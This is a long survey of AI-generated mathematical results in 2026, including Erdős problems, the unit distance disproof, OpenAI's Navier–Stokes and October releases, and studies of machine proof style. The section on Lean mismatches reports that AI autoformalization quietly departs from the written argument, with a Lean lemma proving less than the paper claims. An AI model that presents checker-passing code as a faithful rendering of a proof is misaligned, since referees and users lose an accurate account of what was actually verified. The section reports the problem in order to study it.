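| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |

With these fractions, the amount passing through a large number n is very close to 1/(n log n), whatever n's prime factors are. If every member of the set is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks like 1/log x, which proves the conjecture.

Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Tao said that people had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". People disagree about what the convention was. Castelvecchi writes that mathematicians had begun by translating the problem into probability. Tao first wrote on Bloom's site that they had moved it from whole numbers to a continuous setting, but another participant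 objected that Erdős's original 1935 argument was not continuous. Tao then revised his description, saying that earlier arguments mainly tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one uses all its prime factors.

The proof was written in prose, but it was hard to read at first. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was poor and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened the proof. According to Physics World, Lichtman called the argument a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs.

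It is less clear how the model arrived at it. The published summary of its reasoning never mentions the von Mangoldt function, and Tao suggested that the model had been lucky to pick the one flow that worked so neatly. To find out, the research group Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, with instructions not to search the internet. It claimed a proof in eight runs and rated the conjecture plausible in the other two. None of the ten runs highlighted the von Mangoldt flow, but almost all used random chains of divisors, which serve the same purpose. Tao concluded that the problem has several natural solutions and that mathematicians had settled on a worse approach. Luck may therefore explain the particular flow the first run found, but probably not its general strategy.

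The method has also been useful beyond problem 1196. Alexeev and colleagues used it to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and to prove a corrected version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, which specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the subject. They also used it to solve problem 1217, about long chains of divisors, which another autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first to prove. They had to adapt the method for some of these results because the flow can skip numbers. For example, it can go straight from 12 to 3, missing both 4 and 6. People understood the idea well enough to notice this problem and fix it, which is good evidence of digestion in Tao's sense.

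### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. He found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3).

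On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified proof and nine personal commentaries. The model found the argument in one attempt, but people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to improve the exposition. The version the nine mathematicians read was therefore more polished than the raw output for problem 1196.

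Erdős's own arrangement is a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give more neighbours but need a larger grid, so the exponent falls back towards 1 as n grows.

The grid points can also be treated as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Among these numbers, 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Each prime that splits this way gives a new step of length 1.

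The new construction replaces the grid with number fields, which are larger systems of numbers containing roots of more complicated polynomials. In the fields it uses, a number has f different positions in the plane, not counting mirror images, much as √2 can stand for either 1.414 or −1.414. The simplified version works as follows:

1. Choose a prime that splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors. For each pair, one can decide separately how often to use each factor, so the number of steps of length 1 can grow exponentially with f. In these fields, a number that has length 1 in one position has length 1 in all of them.
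2. Collect the numbers with a fixed denominator whose f positions all lie within a fixed distance of a centre. A step of length 1 moves a number by only 1 in every position, so it often leads to another number in the collection.
3. Keep just one of the f positions of each number. This gives a set of points in the plane, many of them exactly 1 apart.

The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with f, and the construction succeeds if the number of pairs grows faster. For example, if there were 100^f points and 110^f pairs, the number of pairs would always be the number of points raised to the power of about 1.02.

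The main obstacle is in the first step, because not every combination of factors corresponds to an actual number, and in complicated fields too many combinations might be lost. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields in which f grows but the losses stay limited. Number theorists already had such sequences, called infinite class field towers, from work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich. The proof thus connects discrete geometry to algebraic number theory. It also uses the geometry of numbers, which counts the points of a regular lattice inside a region.

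### What specialists made of the disproof

The number theorist Arul Shankar called the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. He noted that Erdős had fixed the field and varied the primes, whereas the new proof fixes the primes and varies the field. That reversal is familiar in parts of number theory. Letting the degree of the field (2f here) grow without limit is less common, but it also has precedents, such as Hendrik Lenstra's use of class field towers to construct error-correcting codes.

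Two of the nine explained why people had missed it. Will Sawin showed that any fixed field gives only Erdős's bound, however high its degree, so the calculation gives no hint that a sequence of fields is worth trying. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields, but he kept the degree bounded because letting it grow is "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. The model's reasoning, unlike the published summary for problem 1196, includes the crucial step. It contains a remark that the enormous degree of some arrangements might be "a source of possible counterexamples", followed by a plan to look more closely at number fields.

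Melanie Matchett Wood thought the nine of them would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one. Nobody had a reason to, since most experts believed the conjecture. She noted that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. In a human paper, this omission would suggest that the author had found the ideas independently, but one cannot assume this of a model that has, in some sense, seen the literature.

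Specialists soon simplified the proof. The model's version used many primes and had to balance their number against the complexity of the fields. Sawin saw that one prime is enough. In the published example the prime is 101, and the fields are built from 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. This version is easier to follow, but its exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), a digest of OpenAI's announcement, says that Sawin has since raised the gain to 0.014.

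Sawin also tried to extend the idea to points in three-dimensional space and to Erdős's related question of how few different distances n points can have, but he found serious obstacles in both cases. For the second question, each suitable prime improves the count only slightly, and making enough primes suitable complicates the fields so much that the gain disappears.

Bloom asked whether people had learned anything about discrete geometry from the proof, and his answer was a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory has much more to offer the subject than people had suspected. But it introduced no new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

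Gowers drew much the same distinction. He misheard the news and spent an evening believing the model had proved the conjecture, which he thought might mean mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. Learning that it was a disproof was "a big relief", because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things without deep insight. He suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this one, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree. Sawin thought even these might not be enough, but Gowers guessed the full list would be fairly short. Even so, Gowers said he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

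### The August results and Gowers's test

In August OpenAI published ten more mathematical results from its latest model. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) mentions them in a survey of the year's successes, which it divides into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Its main example of the first kind is an AI's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which said that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample was hard to find but quick to check. The essay argues that none of the successes required an extensive new theory.

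Both spring results came from questions that people had posed. Daniel Litt, one of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some. A human mathematician usually picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

Gowers also reviewed the record in August. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes him as saying that the successes were mostly counterexamples. He attributed them to wide knowledge and the ability to explore many paths that people would have thought unlikely to work. His proposed test for something more was whether theorems are proved by methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

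The proof for Problem 1196 comes close to passing. It proves a conjecture that people believed, and its method surprised the person who had proved the previous record. In hindsight, the method also looks natural, since the fractions add up to 1 by a basic identity and the reruns reached similar arguments. Its novelty is harder to judge. Combinatorialists already had a standard way of using random chains to limit the size of sets like these, and number theorists had the von Mangoldt function. The model combined the two, which is how people often make progress too, though it falls short of inventing a concept.

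The unit distance proof fits Gowers's general description better than it meets his test. Several specialists found it natural in hindsight, and the growing degree surprised them, but it is a counterexample built largely from existing ideas. Much of the achievement was persisting with an approach that people thought unpromising.

In both cases specialists could judge the method because they had read the proof and rewritten its argument in a few pages. Gamburd notes that nobody has yet done the same with the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released in September.

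## Navier–Stokes, 722 manuscripts and the dispute over understanding (September and October 2026)

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes of a million dollars each. Four weeks later it released 722 more manuscripts. These proofs were too long or too numerous for specialists to understand as quickly as they had understood the spring proofs, and mathematicians began to argue openly about the value of a proof that nobody has understood.

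### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out sharp differences in speed. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether this smoothing always prevents blowup, in which a flow that starts smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a flow in which a smooth outside force pushes an initially still fluid within a bounded region. As time approaches 1, the fluid's speed grows without limit, although its total energy stays bounded. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions with no outside force, which this construction does not address. But the official problem also allows a proof of breakdown with a force,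 and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to have provided one. The company does not intend to claim the prize.

The flow is a vortex that spirals inward while fluid escapes along its axis, so it becomes thinner and faster. When the time left before the blowup shrinks by a factor of 100, the vortex's radius shrinks by a factor of 10, its height shrinks by slightly less, and its top speeds grow by a factor of slightly more than 10. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared. The volume falls by a factor of nearly 1,000 while the square of the speed grows by a factor of a little over 100, so the vortex's energy falls by a factor of almost 10. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays bounded.

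The difficult part is the force. For any flow at all, one can define the force as whatever is needed to balance the equations, but if the flow blows up, this force usually does too. The proof has to find a flow for which the force remains smooth right through the blowup. It does so in four steps:

1. In the core of the vortex, acceleration, pressure and viscosity almost balance each other.
2. Far from the core, the fluid simply circles the axis, more slowly with distance, in a way that needs no force.
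3. Between these regions is a ring where the two flows do not fit together, and the force needed to join them would become infinite. The proof adds rapid ripples to the ring that do most of the force's work.
4. Further corrections remove the remaining errors, leaving a smooth force.

The ripples can supply the momentum missing from the ring because a product can have a nonzero average even when its factors average to zero. Fluid moving outward carries more spin than average, and fluid moving inward carries less. Both movements transfer spin outward, since (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both +1. A tiny force starts each ripple, the vortex makes it grow, and viscosity eventually damps it.

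OpenAI's paper gives human precedents for many of these ingredients. Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi, for example, had used small oscillations in the same way for fluids without viscosity. The construction is therefore continuous with earlier mathematics, and a reader who knows some physics can follow the paper's opening description. People also chose the question, told separate groups of AI agents which version of it to work on, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between the groups.

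The complete argument is much harder to understand. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. Gamburd counts 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Shortly after the announcement, he wrote that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof. He compares it with a related result, also machine-assisted, by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that result to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd presumes people can still read OpenAI's 166 pages, but he expects machines to produce proofs before long that nobody could understand in a lifetime.

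### A checked theorem and an unchecked argument

After the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared parts of the Lean proof with the paper and found that those parts do not correspond to it (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026).

One of their small examples shows how this can happen. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted this proof of the theorem even though the user's own proof was wrong.

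The kernel worked correctly here. In this kind of autoformalization, the AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the stated theorem, and any valid proof is enough. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI can only succeed by departing from it. The AI may also depart from a correct argument. In another example, ChatGPT replaced a correct proof about matrices with a more direct one that omitted the original's main step, a change of coordinates.

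Bastounis and colleagues documented two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof:

- One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control the solution's first m derivatives, the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of the input. The Lean proof needs m + 5, so it establishes a weaker bound.
- In a later step about pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different route. The written proof cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact and ends up with an extra quantity in the bound.

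The Lean proof does not use the stronger bound in the paper's lemma, so the final theorem evidently does not need it. But someone who wants to use the lemma elsewhere cannot rely on the Lean code, because it proves less than the paper claims.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The comparison takes a lot of manual work, so there may be more mismatches than these two.

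The same paper also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it. The paper's result is about all possible texts, however, and people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Mathematicians could ignore Gauss's code for sphere packing because Viazovska had already explained the proof. For Navier–Stokes, Lean has checked 616,000 lines that hardly anyone will read, and referees still need to check the 166 pages that people might read. An AI could translate the Lean proof back into prose, but people would have to check the translation too.

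### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant, or roughly one problem in eleven if each family answers one problem. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to theoretical computer science, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras.

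Information Age (2026) reported in October that OpenAI claimed to have formalized 300 of the main results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published at the end of November, puts the share at about 42%, which matches 300 out of 722. By these figures, more than half of the main results had only a written proof.

Errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's later article, citing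 Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The later article still reports only three withdrawals, but that number would be more reassuring if experts had already read most of the manuscripts.

Few have had time to do so. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean verification. He warned that mathematicians would need time before accepting the results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed just going through the summaries, which fill about 40 pages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

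Readers disagreed about the writing. In the article that Information Age republished, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than the unit distance paper, which had been weak on this point.

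Most of these complaints are about exposition, and poor exposition does not prove that an argument is alien. The first version of the proof for Erdős problem 1196 was also hard to read, but experts found an elegant idea in it. Finding it took the attention of a few people who knew the problem well. Tao had worried that a hundred undigested results would overwhelm such people, and OpenAI released several times that number in one day.

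Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the release were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model made a choice that people had made in nearly all the earlier work. Knowing which results anyone wants would then matter more, and Buzzard's sample, at seven out of 30, is not encouraging.

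### The results of 26 October

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released each in a different way. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* quotes the company's aim of turning "raw research data into scientific understanding".

In mathematics, OpenAI claimed a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns waves. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, the company says this also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which mathematicians had settled in up to three dimensions. The Kakeya conjecture concerns sets in ordinary space that contain a needle pointing in every direction. AlphaEvolve worked on the version of this problem in finite grids. OpenAI released the model's output directly so that researchers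 could examine it and write their own explanations.

The computer science result concerns the kind of true-or-false problem that Heule and colleagues gave to their SAT solvers, with at most three variables in each condition. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst cases. OpenAI claims that the hypothesis is false and that Lean has verified the proof. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm that counts all the solutions in less than exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are leading a group with Ryan Williams to verify and explain the proof. The written proof and the Lean version are both public.

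The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. Another of the Clay Institute's problems asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean formalization matched the problem. The committee has published the formalization, which has about a million lines, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

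Experts accepted this theorem by checking its statement and relying on Lean to check the reasoning. That verified the proof but involved almost no digestion of it, and outsiders cannot try to digest the written proof while the committee withholds it. The methods are partly familiar, though, because the proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

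### What mathematicians want from a proof

Collas (2026) had argued in August, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that theorems, proofs and refutations were always "the residue of the work, not its product". He sees the product as human understanding, which is close to Thurston's position. On this view, even a perfectly reliable machine could leave mathematicians without the understanding they were working for.

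The Navier–Stokes announcement turned this view into a protest. Gamburd reports that 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration within a week. According to Infobae, more than 8,000 signatories complained in a joint statement that OpenAI had rushed to publish, leaving no time to write the proof up properly or cite earlier work. Other mathematicians need exposition and citations to connect a new proof with what they already know.

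Gamburd's own argument is that for three centuries, readers of a published theorem learned the result, who had contributed to it and that somebody understood it. These went together because nobody could produce a deep theorem without understanding it. A machine can now produce the result without that understanding, and its training does not restore the connection, because it rewards any proof that passes a proof checker, whether or not people can read it.

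Gamburd overstates the change when he says there used to be no gap between what mathematicians had certified and what they understood. He puts the exceptions in a footnote, but they include the four colour theorem, whose proof mathematicians have lived with for half a century. His point about training is harder to answer. People can ask a model for clearer prose, but they can't tell from a Lean check alone whether they got it.

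The Association for Human Mathematics went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release of over 700 files a demonstration of power, not scholarship. Fakti reports that the association also objected to companies releasing huge numbers of machine-written texts before people begin checking them. A company can publish in a day what specialists would need years to read, leaving them with most of the work. But a boycott would not make the manuscripts easier to understand, and it would keep out some of the people best able to explain them.

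Others were delighted. Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician and one of the five physicists on the Yang–Mills committee, said the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. The best argument on this side is that a correct answer can be valuable before anyone understands it. Hundreds of papers have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that certain problems have no fast algorithms. If it is false, computer scientists can start looking for those algorithms now. OpenAI cautions that finding them and making them practical will take much more research. That work will presumably require people or machines to understand why the hypothesis failed.

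Yang–Mills gives less support to those who would accept answers without explanations. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. Witten called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He expected more from a proof of the second part, which might explain how quarks bind to form protons and neutrons. A bare answer is therefore worth most when it overturns expectations, because when it confirms them, most of the value has to come from the explanation.

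People can accept machine results without giving up on understanding. Buzzard has spent years promoting Lean, but he told a Royal Society meeting on 29 October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. The practical dispute is over who does the rest and what the companies owe those people.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians formed in September, has tried to answer this. OpenAI calls it independent, although UA.News says the company created it. On 29 September it recommended that AI companies publish results with more transparency, including about the models they used. According to UA.News, it also advised companies to:

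- put results in scientific repositories and add Lean proofs
- explain how they selected the problems
- pay for experts to analyse the results
- avoid choosing individuals to see results before everyone else, since this makes access unequal, biases the selection and borrows the reputations of those chosen

OpenAI has followed some of this advice. For the October release, it gave the number of problems attempted and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts, as International Business Times notes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of mathematics the model still can't do. The Yang–Mills arrangement goes against the advice on access, because five people have a proof that nobody else outside OpenAI can read.

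Lean proofs would help with verification if somebody also compared them with the manuscripts. Otherwise an AI could fix a sign error in the code and leave it in the text. The recommendation to pay experts bears most directly on digestion. OpenAI has promised workshops on the October manuscripts and a conference on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the experts in its October groups are unpaid volunteers.

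## Measured differences between machine and human proofs (October and November 2026)

The mathematicians who called one machine proof "human" and others slop had read only a few texts, and they knew a machine had written them. Two studies in autumn 2026 used counts rather than readers' impressions. One analyzed Lean proofs from the library that OpenAI released with its October manuscripts and compared them with human-written proofs. The other had language models prove Euclid's theorems again.

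### Proof terms and intermediate claims

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) first examined the text of the Lean files. A simple language model trained on mathlib was much worse at predicting OpenAI's code than mathlib's own, but the names of lemmas and variables accounted for 76% of the gap. To compare more than names, Aryal then examined proof terms, the detailed proofs that Lean builds from tactics for the kernel to check.

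This small theorem is adapted from one of Aryal's examples:

```
theorem small_step (x y z : ℕ) (h : x ≤ y) (k : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have m : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans h k
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le m
```

The second line proves an intermediate claim, m, which says that x ≤ z. The third line uses m to reach the conclusion. Logicians call such a claim a *cut*. To eliminate it, one puts the proof of m where its name stood:

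```
Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h k)
```

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that, in standard systems of logic, one can eliminate every cut from a proof, but doing so can make the proof much longer. Suppose a claim takes 10 steps to prove and the rest of the argument uses it three times. Without the cut, those 10 steps appear three times, for a total of 30. With the cut, proving the claim takes 10 steps, naming it takes one and mentioning it takes three, for a total of 14. If the argument uses the claim only once, as with m, the cut adds two steps and saves none. In 1984 the logician George Boolos described an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

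Aryal used this to measure whether each proof is shorter with its intermediate claims than without them, and how much of the possible saving it achieves. To find the possible saving, Aryal eliminated all the cuts, looked for identical stretches of proof and named each one wherever that saved space. Suppose a proof has 64 steps without cuts and 16 after this treatment, while its own useful claims bring it down to 32. Those claims halve the proof once when two halvings were possible, so it achieves half of the available compression.

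### OpenAI's proofs compared with mathlib

OpenAI's library contains 524 projects. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96, with about 36,000 theorems, along with three smaller machine-written collections: Gauss's sphere packing code, AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam problems, and solutions to the 2025 Olympiad by Harmonic's prover, Aristotle. The human-written proofs came from sources that included mathlib and two research projects, one formalizing a theorem about Fourier series and the other the fact that a sphere can be turned inside out. Only 29 of Aristotle's proofs were usable, so the table omits them.

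| Proofs of at least 10 steps | mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proofs | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 |
| Contain an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% |
| Are larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| Share of available compression realized | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% | 30% |

The gap between 40% and 13% arises mainly because mathlib's proofs seldom contain intermediate claims, and only proofs with such claims can be larger because of them. Among those proofs, about 85% of OpenAI's and about three quarters of mathlib's are larger with their claims. Most claims in both libraries are used only once, but a single-use claim can still help a reader by showing where the argument is going, so the extra steps are poor evidence that a proof is hard to follow.

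The gap in realized compression is harder to explain away, because it concerns repetition that better-chosen claims would have removed. But the gap is between shares of small possible reductions in length. Aryal's averages imply that reuse could shorten OpenAI's cut-free proofs by about 8%, and that the claims OpenAI's proofs use shorten them by about 2%. For mathlib, the possible reduction is about 3% and the achieved reduction is about 2%. Better reuse would halve the length of only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs.

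The measure also counts two stretches of proof as a repetition only if they are identical. When a mathematician proves a general lemma and applies it to five different functions, nothing repeats exactly, so the measure does not count the lemma's reuse. Bessis found general lemmas of this kind missing from the sphere packing code.

### How the results changed under controls

Aryal also compared each project's mix of the 300 most common kinds of proof step. Deriving a = c from a = b and b = c counts as the same kind of step whatever a, b and c are. Aryal used a statistical distance that is zero when two collections of projects have the same pattern of mixes and grows as they diverge. OpenAI's projects are 280 bits from mathlib's. To estimate how much difference to expect by chance, Aryal drew random sets of 96 projects from mathlib and measured their distance from the rest, which was typically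 49 bits. Aryal gives OpenAI's distance as 5.8 times the chance level. The corresponding ratio for the human research projects was 1.8.

About a third of OpenAI's distance comes from tools. Calling a tactic such as omega adds a long stretch of routine steps to the proof term. OpenAI's proofs call such automation 21% of the time, compared with 4% for mathlib's. When Aryal counted each of these stretches as a single step, OpenAI's ratio fell to 3.7, and two variants of the test gave 3.4 and 3.9. The ratio for the human research projects fell to 1.1, which is no more than chance. The remaining difference between OpenAI's code and both kinds of human code may come from the subject matter. After Aryal removed the tools' contribution, the most distinctive pattern was chains of lemmas about inequalities, which would also appear in a library with more theorems about inequalities.

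Mathlib's coding conventions also affect the distance. Its maintainers recently replaced the omega tactic with a newer one, lia, that does the same job. If Aryal had counted the two as different, OpenAI's distance would have risen by 36 bits, even though the mathematics was the same.

Several first impressions did not survive:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps per theorem compared with 18.5. Most of the difference comes from automation, and the human research projects have a median of 29.
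- OpenAI's proofs seemed to offer slightly more room for saving through their own claims. Among proofs that call no automation, they do not.
- Unused assumptions are more common in OpenAI's code than in mathlib, but they are just as common in the human research projects.
- With 67 projects, OpenAI seemed to save more than mathlib by reusing a project's own lemmas. With 94, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

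The difference in compression remained but was smaller. Among proofs that call no automation, OpenAI's realize 55% of the available compression, compared with 82% for human research proofs and 86% for mathlib's.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote all the software for the study under Aryal's direction, so independent checks on the software matter. One check used a theorem about cut elimination. At first, over half of the relevant mathlib proofs appeared to violate the theorem, which exposed two errors in the software.

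The human research sample consists of 11 projects from only two efforts. Aryal had to compile everything with one version of Lean, and 20% of the sphere packing theorems and 67% of the Olympiad theorems failed. Longer proofs failed more often, so the remaining sample skews toward shorter ones. The results also describe Lean code, which can differ from the written argument, as the Navier–Stokes case showed.

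Sphere packing also shows that these measures do not form a single scale from human to machine. Its mix of steps is the closest to human code among the machine collections, at 1.4 times the chance level, but it realizes the least compression of any collection. The underlying proof is Viazovska's, so code for an entirely human argument can look very wasteful by that measure.

### Three models prove Euclid again

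In Aryal's study, the people and the machines proved different theorems. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the theorems the same in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* by asking models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions, and all earlier propositions. It had to write a proof and list everything it used. Li and colleagues compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation.

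They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose Heath cites Propositions 4, 5 and 8, and a model cites Propositions 4 and 5, Definition 10 and Common Notion 1. The lists share two of five distinct items, so their similarity is 0.4. On average, two runs of Opus had a similarity of about 0.68, while Opus and Heath had only about 0.37.

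These scores are not directly comparable, because Heath cites far fewer items than the models do. He averages four citations per proposition, while Opus averages nearly eight. If a model cited the same four items as Heath plus four others, it would score only 4/8, or 0.5. Fable and Astra cite more than ten items per proposition, so their typical proof could score at most about 0.4 even if it included all of Heath's citations. Comparisons between two runs of Opus are not limited in this way, because both runs cite about the same number of items.

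The figure of 0.68 also compares Opus with itself, so it mainly shows that the model is consistent. Li and colleagues report that different models are also generally closer to one another than to Heath. But the models all cite nearly everything, which would make their lists similar even if their arguments differed.

### Building from the ground up

About 40% of Opus's citations are to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up" and describe it as a tendency to start from foundations instead of citing established results. But Opus also cites earlier theorems more often than Heath, about 2,100 times per run compared with about 1,600. The totals suggest that Opus cites established results as well as many foundational items that Heath often leaves for the reader to supply.

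Two other results support the ground-up description better. When Li and colleagues counted only citations of theorems, the models still cited results from further back in the *Elements* than Heath did. In proofs where Opus took a different route from Heath's, 47% of the items that only Opus cited were results that Heath's own citations ultimately depend on. Instructing Astra to prefer established propositions had a negligible effect, although that instruction does not include permission to omit obvious citations.

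An AI judge also compared the arguments themselves:

| | Same citations as Heath | Same route, different detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% |

By this judgment, Opus followed Heath's route nearly three quarters of the time. Of the two newer models, Fable followed it more often than Opus did, and Astra less often. Both newer models cite about 2.6 times as many items as Heath does. A model can therefore cite many more items than Heath and still reason much as he does, and the three models do not all choose routes in the same way.

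The judge's verdicts warrant some caution. Two of the researchers reviewed the proofs it had flagged as wrong and 18 of those it had classified as taking a different route from Heath's. They agreed with it on all 18, although four were borderline. They did not review a sample of the proofs it had classified as following Heath's route, which are the large majority, and the figures for Fable and Astra come from the judge alone.

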